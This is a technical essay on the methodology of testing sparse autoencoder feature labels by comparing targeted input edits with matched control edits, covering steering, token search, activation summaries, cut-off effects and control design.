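# Testing whether input edits raise chosen sparse autoencoder features more than control edits

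## Sparse autoencoder features and the claim under test

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, such as a language model. It rewrites each vector of that activity as a long list of non-negative numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. Each position in the list is a feature, and the number there is the feature's activation. Many features are active on inputs that share something recognisable, such as a language, topic or turn of phrase, so researchers use them to describe what information the larger network holds about its input.

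A feature's label is a hypothesis, and researchers often test it by editing the input. They add a hedge or an insult to a text and check whether the features labelled "uncertainty" or "hostility" become more active. A rise can support the label, but it may also happen simply because the edit made the text longer, changed its tone, or disturbed the network's activity enough to move hundreds of features at once. How much a rise supports the label therefore depends on which other edits the researchers tried and which other features they checked.

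### Encoder, decoder and sparse code

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one vector per token at every layer. An SAE works on the vectors of a single layer. Its encoder turns a vector $x$ into the sparse code $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the older form as

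$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Row $j$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction $w_j$, which determines how active feature $j$ is on a given vector. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction $d_j$, which the feature contributes to the rebuilt vector when it is active. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty drives most activations to zero.

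The form that Gao and colleagues propose instead does without the penalty:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})).$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The TopK code also applies a ReLU, so that no activation can be negative, and *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), a paper on SAEs for vision models, includes that step in the definition. Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, uses another variant, JumpReLU. It leaves a value unchanged if the value reaches a learned threshold and otherwise returns zero (Jørgensen and Hansen, *Steering LLMs?*, 2026). The SAEs for the Qwen3-8B model in *Qwen-Scope* (2026) turn a vector of 4,096 numbers into about 64,000 features and keep 50 or 100 of them.

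All of these functions hide changes below a cut-off, so an edit can raise a feature's value before the cut-off and still leave its activation at zero. In a TopK SAE, the cut-off also depends on the other features. Only $k$ features can be active on each token, so a feature that becomes active displaces another, whose own value may not have changed. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) encountered this with models of brain signals (EEG) in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*. In the dataset they checked, every token had exactly 32 active features, so increases and decreases in how often features were active cancelled out across the whole dictionary, and they had to use absolute changes.

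### How a feature gets its label

Training gives each feature an index number but no name. Researchers usually collect the texts on which the feature is most active and look for what those texts share, or have a language model do so and write a short description. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes grading the description by having a second language model use it to predict the feature's activations on example texts. Better predictions earn a better score.

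Researchers can also start from the concept. In the contrastive method that *Qwen-Scope* outlines, a researcher collects texts with and without the property and picks the features whose mean activation differs most between the two sets. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, which users had already tagged by topic, and looked for features whose activity predicted a tag. Their score builds on F1, which combines precision (how often the property is present when the feature is active) with recall (how often the feature is active when the property is present). *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) also uses F1.

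A feature's label can score well and still be wrong. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description covering every instance of "stop" scored well because the scoring method gave recall heavy weight. A feature labelled "uncertainty" might also respond only to the phrase "not sure", or to first-person remarks of any kind, and a few of its top texts would look much the same in all three cases.

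### Two things called steering

Researchers often check a label by steering, and the word covers two different experiments. Usually it means adding the feature's decoder direction to the network's activity at one layer,

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_j,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and letting the network carry on from there. Jørgensen and Hansen use a variant: they set the feature's activation to a fixed value, decode the altered code, and add back whatever part of the original vector the SAE had failed to reconstruct. But people also speak of steering when they leave the network alone and change the prompt, for instance by telling the model to bring up baseball in every answer. The claim under test here concerns edits to the input.

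Mixing the two up leads to a bad inference. Suppose someone adds $\alpha d_j$ to the activity and then encodes the result with the same SAE at the same layer. Before any cut-off, the value of feature $j$ is the dot product of $w_j$ with the vector, plus constants, so the addition changes it by exactly $\alpha\, w_j \cdot d_j$. Gao and colleagues begin training with the encoder set to the transpose of the decoder, so $w_j$ initially equals $d_j$. If decoder directions have unit length, as in the SAEs of Makelov and colleagues, the change at that point would be $\alpha$. Training then adjusts the two matrices separately, but an encoder direction unrelated to its decoder direction would give poor reconstructions, so the dot product should normally stay positive. The feature therefore tends to rise because its decoder direction was added, regardless of what the feature means.

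The same arithmetic can also make the effect look specific to the chosen feature. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look Before You Steer* that adding $\alpha d_j$ also shifts other features by roughly $\alpha c$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity between the other feature's decoder direction and $d_j$. Since $c$ is below one, the steered feature should rise more than its neighbours, and far more than unrelated features, even if it has no coherent meaning.

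Steering can also produce activity vectors unlike those the SAE was trained on. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports that steering a Qwen model with a coefficient of −1,000 made its activity vectors 1.57 times as long as before, and it is unclear how well an SAE encodes activity so far from its training data. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) reports a related problem when researchers feed an SAE only the steering vector. Steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activity vectors, and rescaling them does not solve the problem.

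Adding a direction is a good experiment when the outcome of interest is the network's output. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, the edit copies the activations of five features from a donor prompt into another prompt, and the outcome is the verb the model prefers. The edit counts as a success only if the donor's values change the verb and a control prompt's values do not. But this kind of experiment measures a feature's effect on the output, and a feature that tracks something in the input need not produce it in the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives each feature an input score and an output score, and reports that features with high input scores are relatively ineffective for steering even when they look relevant to the concept. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a feature that was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because of the texts that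 activated it most. Strong amplification cut the rate of disclaimers from 87.5% to zero. At half that strength, the model wrote in a contemplative voice instead, though only a minority of the samples were fully coherent. Steering results, whether positive or negative, therefore don't settle whether "uncertainty" is the right label for what a feature tracks in the input.

*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes an experiment that falls between the two senses. The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B with a feature's decoder direction, generated 896 short continuations, ran the text back through the model, and encoded the resulting activations with a sparse autoencoder. They defined the steering vector's effect as the difference in mean feature activations between steered and unsteered text, and used these measurements to build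 better vectors, a method they call SAE-targeted steering. Because the activations are measured on generated text, steering with a feature's direction does not guarantee that the feature's measured activation will rise. For example, one feature is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it raised features for digits and years, which come next in a date, but the month feature was not among the ten largest rises.

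In this example, which Chalnev and colleagues say they cherry-picked, the feature that rose most has no clear pattern and is active on 45% of tokens. It rose more than three times as much as the next feature. It also rose most when they steered with a feature for the word "say". Anyone who had chosen this feature in advance would have seen it rise both times, whatever label they had given it.

### Three claims of rising strength

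Suppose the base inputs are product reviews, and a researcher has chosen in advance a few features labeled "uncertainty". The targeted edit adds a hedging sentence to each review, such as "I am not sure, but it might last a year." The control edit adds a neutral sentence of equal length to the same review, such as "It came in a brown box with a printed manual." Let $x_i$ be review $i$, $x_i^{T}$ the version with the hedge, and $x_i^{C}$ the version with the neutral sentence. Let $a_j(x)$ be the activation of feature $j$ on text $x$, summarized as a single number.

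The weakest claim is that the targeted edit raises the chosen features. It concerns the activation change,

$$\Delta_{ij}^{T} = a_j(x_i^{T}) - a_j(x_i),$$

and the evidence it needs is a positive average over many reviews. No control is necessary, and for that reason the claim says little. If the chosen features respond to any extra sentence at the end of a review, they will pass.

The rise is edit-specific if it is larger under the targeted edit than under matched control edits. The quantity for this is the excess change, the activation change under the targeted edit minus the one under the control edit:

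$$D_{ij} = \Delta_{ij}^{T} - \Delta_{ij}^{C} = a_j(x_i^{T}) - a_j(x_i^{C}).$$

The researcher should still encode the unedited reviews, even though the base activation cancels in $D$, because $D$ can also be positive when the hedge has no effect and the neutral sentence lowers the feature. A rise is edit-specific only if both $\Delta^{T}$ and $D$ are positive.

An EEG study by Cao and colleagues shows how much a result can depend on the control edit. Removing the alpha band (8–12 Hz) from the recordings changed the features' activation frequency 7.33 times as much as removing a control band of equal width, averaged over 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer. But removing the alpha band also distorted the signal far more. When they scaled the two edits to equal distortion, the ratio fell to 1.42, and in 8 of the 27 combinations it was no longer above one. They conclude only that the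 features are more sensitive to alpha removal than to this one control, since showing specificity would require a range of other edits of the same size. They also say that the strength of this confound has not been tested in language models.

An effect can remain after matching for size. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three features together, they got placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activity equally. They measured outputs under steering, but the same logic applies to input edits.

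The strongest of the three claims is that the rise is feature-specific: it is edit-specific, and it is larger in the chosen features than in comparison features. With $S$ for the set of chosen features and $M$ for the set of comparison features, the feature contrast for review $i$ is

$$F_i = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} D_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} D_{ij}.$$

A hedging sentence may change the register of the whole review and raise many features by more than a sentence about packaging does. The "uncertainty" features would then have a positive $D$, but so would many others, and $F$ would be near zero. Evidence for a feature-specific rise requires both a positive average $F$ and a positive average $D$ in the chosen features. The condition on $D$ is especially important in a TopK SAE, where $F$ can turn positive just because the hedge pushes some comparison features out of the top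 $k$.

Even a feature-specific rise does not prove that the label is right. Cao and colleagues treat naming a feature's meaning as a further claim, beyond specificity, that needs its own evidence. In the product reviews, the hedging sentence contains "I" and "not", while the control sentence about the box contains neither. A feature for first-person remarks would therefore rise under the hedge but not under the control, and it would rise more than most comparison features. A researcher who had labelled it "uncertainty" would see the result they hoped for even though the label was wrong.

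## Making a targeted edit and measuring the activation change

Every edit adds something besides its intended content, as the hedging sentence added "I" and "not" to the product reviews. This extra material depends on how the researcher makes the edit, and its effect on the result depends on how they combine thousands of activations into one number.

### Inserting words

The simplest edit is to insert the same word or sentence into every base input. The researcher then knows exactly which tokens are new and can put a control sentence in the same place. Some studies insert only a few tokens, such as words typical of reasoning, into texts that contain no reasoning.

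An insertion makes the text longer, moves every later token to a new position, and may interrupt the flow. In models such as GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so an insertion can't change the activations on earlier words. A hedge at the end of a review can therefore show only that the features respond to the added words. A hedge at the start can change the activations on all the original words, so the researcher has to put the hedge earlier to find out whether it also changes how the model represents the rest of the review.

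### Rewriting with a language model

A researcher can instead ask a language model to make the whole review sound less certain. The result usually reads better than a review with a stock sentence attached, but the researcher has less control over what changes. *RATE* (2024), which uses rewrites to study the models that score answers during training, reports two problems with this method. When the text was phrased as a question, the language model often answered it instead of rewriting it, so the researchers added an instruction not to answer. When the text had no clear sentiment, rewriting its sentiment produced strange wording, such as "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square" in a neutral question about folding clothes. The researchers looked for such cases by hand and kept only datasets in which the attribute was well defined throughout.

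*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses a stricter check for a different purpose, which is to produce user messages with a single wrong detail. A language model accepts an edit only if it replaces one value in the original and changes nothing else, apart from trivial differences in spacing and apostrophes. The check rejects additions, such as turning "48" into "48 of her closest friends", and limits how much the length of the value may change. This check suits numbers and names. A hedge is rarely a single value, but a researcher can still require that the rest of the review stay the same and that the length stay within set limits.

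A language model can also write new texts from the feature's label alone. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores a label by having a language model write several texts to fit it and taking the highest activation among them. In one example, a feature of Gemma-2-9B had a label about web development and programming instructions, and a text written to fit it, about an HTML button, gave an activation of zero. Another label for the same feature, about the Dart programming language, led to a text with an activation of 135.54, well above the feature's previous recorded maximum of 80.589. So a zero may mean only that the label was too broad. But the successful text also repeats several terms from its label, including "dart:core" and "Zone", so it doesn't establish whether the feature responds to Dart code in general or to those particular strings. Texts written from scratch also have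 no base input, so there is no activation change to compute.

### Searching for tokens with gradients

The edits so far start from an idea of what the feature means. Token search starts from the feature and looks for whatever text raises it most. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, introduced a widely used version, Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO). It builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for attacking language models that swaps one token at a time and tends to produce gibberish. For a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens, EPO maximises

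$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} H\big(m(t_{\le i}),\, t_{i+1}\big).$$

$f(t)$ is the activation to raise, and $m(t_{\le i})$ is the language model's prediction of the next token from the first $i$ tokens. $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. The second term therefore penalizes text that the model predicts poorly, with weight $\lambda$.

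The best weight differs from feature to feature, so EPO works with $M$ values of $\lambda$ at once:

1. Start with $M$ prompts, either random or supplied by the researcher.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the objective for every possible token at every position. This gives a rough estimate of how much each swap would help.
3. Keep the $k$ most promising tokens at each position, and make $r$ variants of each prompt by swapping one token.
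4. Run the model on all the variants, keep the best one for each $\lambda$, and return to step 2.

Thompson and colleagues used 12-token prompts, eight values of $\lambda$, 32 variants per prompt and 300 rounds. The search often gets stuck at a prompt that no single swap improves, so every 30 rounds EPO discards all prompts but one and restarts from it.

The output is a trade-off curve, or Pareto frontier, showing the highest activation found at each level of fluency. For one neuron of the Pythia-12B model, the curve ran from an activation of 4.61 at a perplexity of 57 to 6.78 at a perplexity of about 14,600. The lower-activation prompt ended in "has not escaped entirely un", and the higher-activation prompt ended in "ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un". Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy. Ordinary 12-token passages had an average cross-entropy of 3.7 with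 a standard deviation of 1.1, so the researchers treat a cross-entropy below about 6 as within the normal range.

"Fluent Dreaming for Language Models" applied evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO) to neurons, output words and random directions, and left SAE features to later work. Its results for a neuron that responds to "for example" and similar phrases still suggest caution in using the method for edits. The search stacked such phrases together, as in "ie for example", and reached higher activations than natural text did. The result also depended heavily on the random start, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs on this neuron.

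#### ContextBench

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) extended the method to SAE features in *ContextBench*, a benchmark that includes 205 features from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They picked the features by hand to vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they activate on one token or across a paragraph. They excluded features active on more than 2% or less than 0.001% of tokens.

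They also propose two variants of EPO, since some improvements require changing several tokens at once. EPO-Assist shows the current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and adds its suggestions to the pool. EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of the tokens with the highest activations every 15 rounds, plus a random selection of the others. LLaDA, a second language model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text, then rewrites the remaining tokens.

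To compare features, Graham and colleagues divide each activation by the highest one found in a training corpus. They count only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they took from human writing. In a sample that people rated for fluency, lower cross-entropy correlated strongly with higher ratings (0.94). The results for the 102 Gemma features follow.

| Source of the text | Mean highest activation (corpus maximum = 1) | 95% interval |
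|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 3.02 to 4.70 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 2.80 to 4.47 |
| EPO | 3.11 | 2.51 to 3.85 |
| GCG | 2.11 | 1.54 to 2.82 |
| Top examples from the corpus | 0.85 | 0.50 to 1.49 |
| GPT-4o, given the label and top examples | 0.45 | 0.36 to 0.53 |

Gradient search clearly finds stronger inputs than a language model working from the label. The gain from the two variants of EPO is less certain. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60.0% of features, with an interval from 50.5% to 69.6%. EPO-Assist beat it on 57.0%, with an interval that includes 50%.

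The search can also reveal a bad label. The published description of one feature misled GPT-4o, but the EPO methods showed that the feature responds mostly to the number "1".

Graham and colleagues also counted shortcuts in another task, where the methods edit a sentence in a short story to make a target word the likely continuation. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO and GCG each inserted the target word itself in eight, and EPO-Assist did so in two. Other shortcuts were rarer. In a story about a healthcare plan, the target was "rash" in the sense of hasty, but EPO wrote about shingles and fever, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense. In another story, adding "however" after a sentence about new locks changed the likely continuation from "secure" to "vulnerable".

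They give no such counts for SAE features, but the same thing could easily happen there. A search for text that raises an "uncertainty" feature might produce text that just repeats "uncertain". Graham and colleagues point out that such a shortcut can be informative, since it shows that the feature responds to a word and not to an idea. It is a problem if the researcher then presents the text as an expression of doubt. Thompson and colleagues banned the target word when they searched for prompts that lead to a given output word, which removes the crudest shortcut. But an SAE feature has no single target word, so the researcher would have to build a list of banned words from the texts that activate it most.

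#### ADAPT

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) changes the search procedure. It first grows several separate groups of prompts by adding tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, keeping the best prompts at each step. It then improves them by swapping tokens, using both gradients and the model's predictions to choose the swaps. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of 486 features from six layers of Gemma-2-2B, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST, a gradient-free search, on 84.0%. The paper doesn't compare ADAPT with the two variants from ContextBench.

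GCG also beat EPO here, on 63.2% of features, whereas EPO beat GCG on 92.4% in ContextBench. Their ranking depends heavily on whether the text has to be readable. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency in scoring and let GCG improve six independent prompts, while ContextBench discarded most of GCG's output as unnatural.

Fluency matters in an edit test because, if the targeted text is garbled and the control text is not, any feature that responds to garbled text will rise. Cardoso and colleagues doubt that a fluency penalty helps people understand a feature. Adding one to GCG lowered the activations it reached, and three raters did not find the resulting prompts significantly easier to interpret. Their doubt may well be right when the aim is to find out what a feature responds to, rather than to compare edits.

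Using token search as the targeted edit has a more basic problem. The search keeps whatever raises the feature, so a rise is almost guaranteed and is weak evidence for any particular label. A control edit would need the same amount of search. I expect token search to be most useful earlier, for generating hypotheses (such as that the feature responds to the number "1") that the researcher can then test with ordinary insertions in new texts.

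### Editing images

SAEs for vision models work in much the same way, with image patches in place of tokens. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains them on the vectors a vision transformer computes for individual patches. To edit an image, the researcher can paste in an object, repaint a region or have an image generator change the scene, as some studies of driving scenes do.

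An image has a fixed number of patches, so the edit doesn't make the input longer, but every added object covers something else. Edits also tend to change edges, shadows, texture and sharpness around the object. Vision transformers normally let every patch use information from every other patch, so an edit in one corner can change activations across the whole image. In a causal language model, by contrast, inserting text doesn't change the activations on the words before it.

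Image search has a longer history than token search, because pixels can change gradually. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise and adjusts the image to maximise the activation of one SAE feature. For a feature linked to golf balls, circular shapes appeared first and then a recognisable ball. Like token search, this helps a researcher guess what a feature responds to, but there is no realistic base image to compare the result with.

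### From many activations to one number

For a review of $n$ tokens, the SAE produces $n$ activations of feature $j$, one per token. The researcher has to decide how to summarize them as $a_j(x)$, the quantity used in the earlier formulas.

Each SAE belongs to one layer, so choosing the features also determines the layer. If SAEs are available for several layers, the researcher should pick the layer before looking at the test results. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* that features from middle layers were slightly better than early or late ones for recognising things like toxic or harmful text. Middle layers are therefore a reasonable default, though telling two sets of texts apart is a different task from detecting the effect of an edit.

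Common ways to summarize a feature's activations across a text are the maximum, mean, or sum over tokens, and the activation on the last token. Published comparisons don't show that any one of these is best in general. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which looks for environmental, social and governance themes in texts, the last token worked best for the environmental theme and the maximum worked best for the social and governance themes. Gallifant and colleagues got good results by summing the activations, then setting the result to one if the sum exceeded a threshold and to zero otherwise.

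The order of encoding and summarising matters too. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a study of how to detect false statements by language models, compared taking the maximum with taking the mean, both on raw vectors and on features that a small network had extracted from each token. The maximum did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings on raw vectors, but better in all twelve after feature extraction. This favours encoding each token first and summarising afterwards. Averaging the vectors first keeps broad topics but loses details specific to single tokens, according to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which trains its SAEs on averaged vectors. An ordinary SAE is trained only on vectors of single tokens, and an average may look quite unlike them.

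#### How added length affects the maximum and the mean

Suppose the activations on a review of $n$ tokens add up to $S$, and the researcher appends $m$ tokens whose activations add up to $s$. The original activations stay the same, so the mean changes by

$$\frac{S+s}{n+m} - \frac{S}{n} = \frac{m}{n+m}\left(\frac{s}{m} - \frac{S}{n}\right).$$

Adding a sentence raises a feature's mean activation only if the feature is more active, on average, on the new words than on the old ones. If the feature was already active throughout the review, its mean can fall even though the added sentence activates it.

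Appending text cannot lower the maximum or the sum of a feature's activations, whatever the text or feature. Over many reviews, almost any feature will therefore show a positive average activation change under either measure, so the weakest of the three claims is met almost automatically. Longer additions are also more likely to raise the maximum because they provide more chances for a high value.

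A control sentence with the same number of tokens removes much of this effect. If the activations sum to $s^C$ over the control sentence and $s^T$ over the targeted one, the excess change in the mean is $(s^T - s^C)/(n+m)$. The original review's activations cancel only because the two sentences have the same length. The researcher should count tokens with the model's own tokeniser, since sentences with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens.

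The two summaries can lead to different conclusions even when the edits are the same length. In this made-up example, the base review has ten tokens, and each edit appends ten more.

| Version | Activations of the feature | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base review | 2 on five tokens, 0 on five | 2 | 1.0 |
| With the hedge | as before, plus 6 on one token and 0 on nine | 6 | 0.8 |
| With the neutral sentence | as before, plus 1 on eight tokens and 0 on two | 2 | 0.9 |

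The hedge raises the feature's maximum activation by 4, and the excess change is also 4. It lowers the mean activation by 0.2, with an excess change of −0.1. Researchers could therefore report an edit-specific rise or fall from the same activations, depending on whether they used the maximum or the mean.

The maximum suits a claim about a feature that should respond to a particular word or phrase, and the mean suits a claim about tone or topic throughout a text. ContextBench reports such a reversal. GCG beat EPO on 6.3% of features when the search and the scoring both used the maximum, and on 68.4% when both used the mean. A researcher who tries both summaries and reports the better one has run two tests, so the main summary needs to be fixed in advance. The other can be reported next to it.

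#### Edited and unedited words

A summary of a feature's activation over the whole text combines its activation on the new words with any change in its activation on the words that were already there. Separating the two is often more informative.

Averaging activations over only the unedited words keeps the edit's vocabulary and length from entering the average directly, because those words are the same in the base, targeted and control versions. If an "uncertainty" feature rises on a sentence about battery life because a hedge came before it, the feature is responding to more than the words "not sure". This comparison works only for words that follow the edit. The edit also shifts the positions of those words, which is another reason to match the control edit's length to the targeted edit's.

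When an edit adds a sentence, the base review has no corresponding words, so the researcher can't compute the activation change on the edited words alone. The researcher can still compute the excess change by comparing the hedge directly with the neutral sentence. To measure the activation change too, the researcher can either replace an existing sentence instead of adding one, so that all three versions have a sentence in that place, or measure the change over the whole text.

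#### The first token

Language models often produce very large values in a few dimensions at the first position of a text, largely regardless of its content. In the middle layers of many models, these *massive activations* account for most of the variance along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs trained on such data use a group of features to reconstruct that direction, and that in Llama-3.1-8B these features are active almost only at the first position. If a chosen feature is one of them, its maximum will come from the first token, and no edit later in the text will change it. Its mean will also include a large constant unrelated to the review.

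Leaving out the first token in every version is therefore a sensible default, but it does not always help. In Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% afterwards, so outliers also occur at other tokens. For such a model, the researcher could exclude tokens with exceptionally long vectors by applying the same preset rule to every version.

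#### Putting features on one scale

One feature may typically reach 2 when active and another 80, so the second would dominate any average of their changes. To prevent this, the researcher can divide each feature's change by $\sigma_j$, the standard deviation of $a_j(x)$ over held-out texts, which are texts not used to choose the features or run the test. If $a_j(x)$ is a maximum over tokens, $\sigma_j$ should be the standard deviation of that maximum.

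Dividing each activation change by the feature's standard deviation gives rare features more weight. If a feature has the value $v$ in a fraction $p$ of texts and is zero in the rest, its standard deviation is $v\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Going from zero to $v$ is then a change of 3.3 standard deviations for a feature active in one text in ten, and about 32 for a feature active in one text in a thousand. A few rare features could dominate the average, so it helps to report the unscaled changes too. A feature that is never active in the held-out texts has a standard deviation of zero and needs a separate rule.

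The studies of token search scale activations differently. Graham and colleagues, like Cardoso and colleagues, divide by the highest activation in a corpus. This scale is easy to understand, since a value above one exceeds every example in the corpus, but the divisor depends on a single extreme text and will tend to grow with the size of the corpus. The scale also becomes unstable when the divisor is small. In ContextBench's results for mean activation, EPO's scaled values ranged from about −120 to 651, probably because some reference means were close to zero. Thompson and colleagues subtract the mean activation on 1,024 random prompts and divide by the standard deviation. This is closer to the scale proposed here, but random strings of tokens are a poor guide to how much a feature varies in product reviews.

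### What the cut-off does to the measure

Most features are inactive on most texts, so for many reviews the activation will be exactly zero before and after the edit. A small average change may come from a slight rise in every review or a large rise in a few. The researcher should report how many reviews showed any change in activation.

Inactive features also push the average change upwards, because an activation of zero can only rise. If an edit merely disturbs the network's activity at random, some inactive features will cross the cut-off, and their average change will be positive. An equally disruptive control edit would produce the same rise, which is another reason to rely on the excess change over the control.

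In a JumpReLU SAE, a feature's activation stays at zero until its underlying value passes a threshold, then jumps to that value. Suppose the threshold is 3. An edit that raises the underlying value from 0.5 to 2.9 leaves the activation at zero, while an edit that raises it from 2.9 to 3.1 moves the activation from zero to 3.1. Measuring only the activation change therefore misses the first edit's effect, even though that edit raised the underlying value by 2.4 and the second raised it by only 0.2.

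In TopK SAEs, an edit can also push a feature out of the top $k$, the displacement described earlier. Suppose $k$ is 3 and the four largest pre-activations on a token are 9, 7, 5.0 and 4.9, with the "uncertainty" feature at 5.0. An edit that raises only the fourth feature, from 4.9 to 5.1, drops the "uncertainty" feature's activation from 5.0 to zero.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and measured the probability that a feature active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. For rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of samples, this probability fell from 0.645 at $k = 32$ to 0.497 at $k = 128$. The number of features in the SAE made almost no difference.

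Allowing more active features (a larger $k$) makes features less stable because the values near the cut-off lie closer together. As $k$ increased, the share of examples in which the lowest-ranked active feature and the highest-ranked inactive one differed by less than 0.01 rose from 10% to 54%. Paraphrasing deactivated 94.1% of the active features closest to the cut-off, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One rare feature ranked last among the 128 active features, 0.022 above the cut-off, and fell to rank 155 when the researchers paraphrased the sentence.

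A feature can also be lost while it is still among the top $k$. When $k$ is large, some of the top values are negative, and the ReLU sets them to zero. The size of the problem also varies by model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare features stayed active with a probability of 0.929 even at $k = 128$. Huang and colleagues averaged the token vectors of each text before encoding them, so their figures may not apply exactly to activations measured token by token.

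In an edit test, a control rewrite can make the excess change positive by switching a chosen feature off. Also requiring the activation change to be positive catches the simplest version of this error. A better safeguard is to save, for every token, the cut-off and each feature's value before the cut-off is applied. If the activation falls while the underlying value stays the same or rises, another feature has displaced it.

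Token search needs a feature's value from before the activation cut-off, because an inactive feature has a gradient of zero after it, which gives no information about which token changes would raise the feature. ContextBench's results include negative activations, which an SAE's final code cannot contain, so they were presumably measured before the cut-off. These results are not directly comparable with activations measured after the cut-off, so a study that uses search to make its edits should measure both.

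## Choosing control edits

The control sentence in the running example, "It came in a brown box with a printed manual," matches the hedge in length and position but not in vocabulary or personal tone. If a language model had written the hedge, the box sentence wouldn't match that model's style either. Differences like these could explain why the hedge might raise the chosen features more than the control does. Any single control leaves some such explanations open, so most tests need several controls, each chosen to test a particular explanation.

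### What a control should share with the targeted edit

A control edit should resemble the targeted edit in every respect that could raise the chosen features without the concept.

| Property | How to check it | What can go wrong if the edits differ |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Count the added tokens with the model's tokeniser | The longer edit has more chances of a high maximum |
| Position | Insert both edits at the same place | An early edit affects more of the original words than a late one |
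| Fluency | Compare the cross-entropy of the edited passages | Features for garbled text rise under one edit only |
| Topic | Keep the subject matter the same | Features for the new topic rise |
| Distance from the base input | Count the changed tokens, and measure how far the activity vectors move | The more disruptive edit moves more features |
| Editing tool | Use the same model, instructions and settings | The tool's habits of wording appear in one version only |
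| Search effort | Allow the same number of candidates and rounds | The edit with more attempts behind it looks stronger |

These requirements can conflict. The hedge is about how long the product will last, while the control sentence is about its box. "It will last a year" would match the topic better, but it expresses confidence, and a feature for how sure the writer is, whether confident or unsure, might respond to both this sentence and the hedge. If no single sentence both matches the topic and avoids the concept, the researcher can use two controls and report both.

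A researcher can write about twenty candidate controls for each review, measure the properties in the table, and keep the closest match. The researcher should do this before looking at the chosen features. Otherwise it's easy to keep the controls that happen to leave those features low.

Distance is probably the hardest property to match, because it can reasonably be measured either in the text or in the network's activity. Deleting "not" changes one token but may move the activity a long way. In the EEG study by Cao and colleagues, most of the apparent effect disappeared once the two edits distorted the signal equally, so the choice of measure can decide the result. Matching how far the activity vectors move is stricter, because part of the movement the hedge causes comes from the concept itself, and the control has to disturb the network just as much by other means.

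The control must also lack the concept. Researchers can check this by showing people or a language model the edited reviews, unlabeled and in random order, and asking whether each reviewer sounds uncertain. If they often answer yes for the control texts, the excess change will understate the effect and the control needs replacing.

### No edit, an empty edit and neutral text

The unedited review is the weakest control. Subtracting its activation rules out only that the feature was already as active before the edit. Encoding the same text twice gives the same activations, apart from rounding, so any difference from the unedited review counts as a change, even if its cause is trivial.

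An empty edit uses the same tool as the targeted edit but does not change the concept. A language model that rewrites a review to sound less certain may also correct the spelling, lengthen the sentences and replace slang. For the control, the researcher asks the same model to rewrite the review and keep its degree of certainty. Both versions then share the model's usual style, so a feature that responds to polished prose should rise equally in both. The method in *RATE* rewrites each text twice, so that both texts in a comparison come from the language model.

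An empty edit is a weak control if it changes much less of the input than the edit being tested. A language model may change three words when asked to rewrite a review and keep its certainty, but thirty when asked to make the review uncertain. The researcher therefore has to compare how much each edit changes the text, and may have to ask for a fuller rewrite as the control. For images, an empty edit repaints the same region with what was already there, which reproduces the generator's changes in sharpness and texture without adding the new object.

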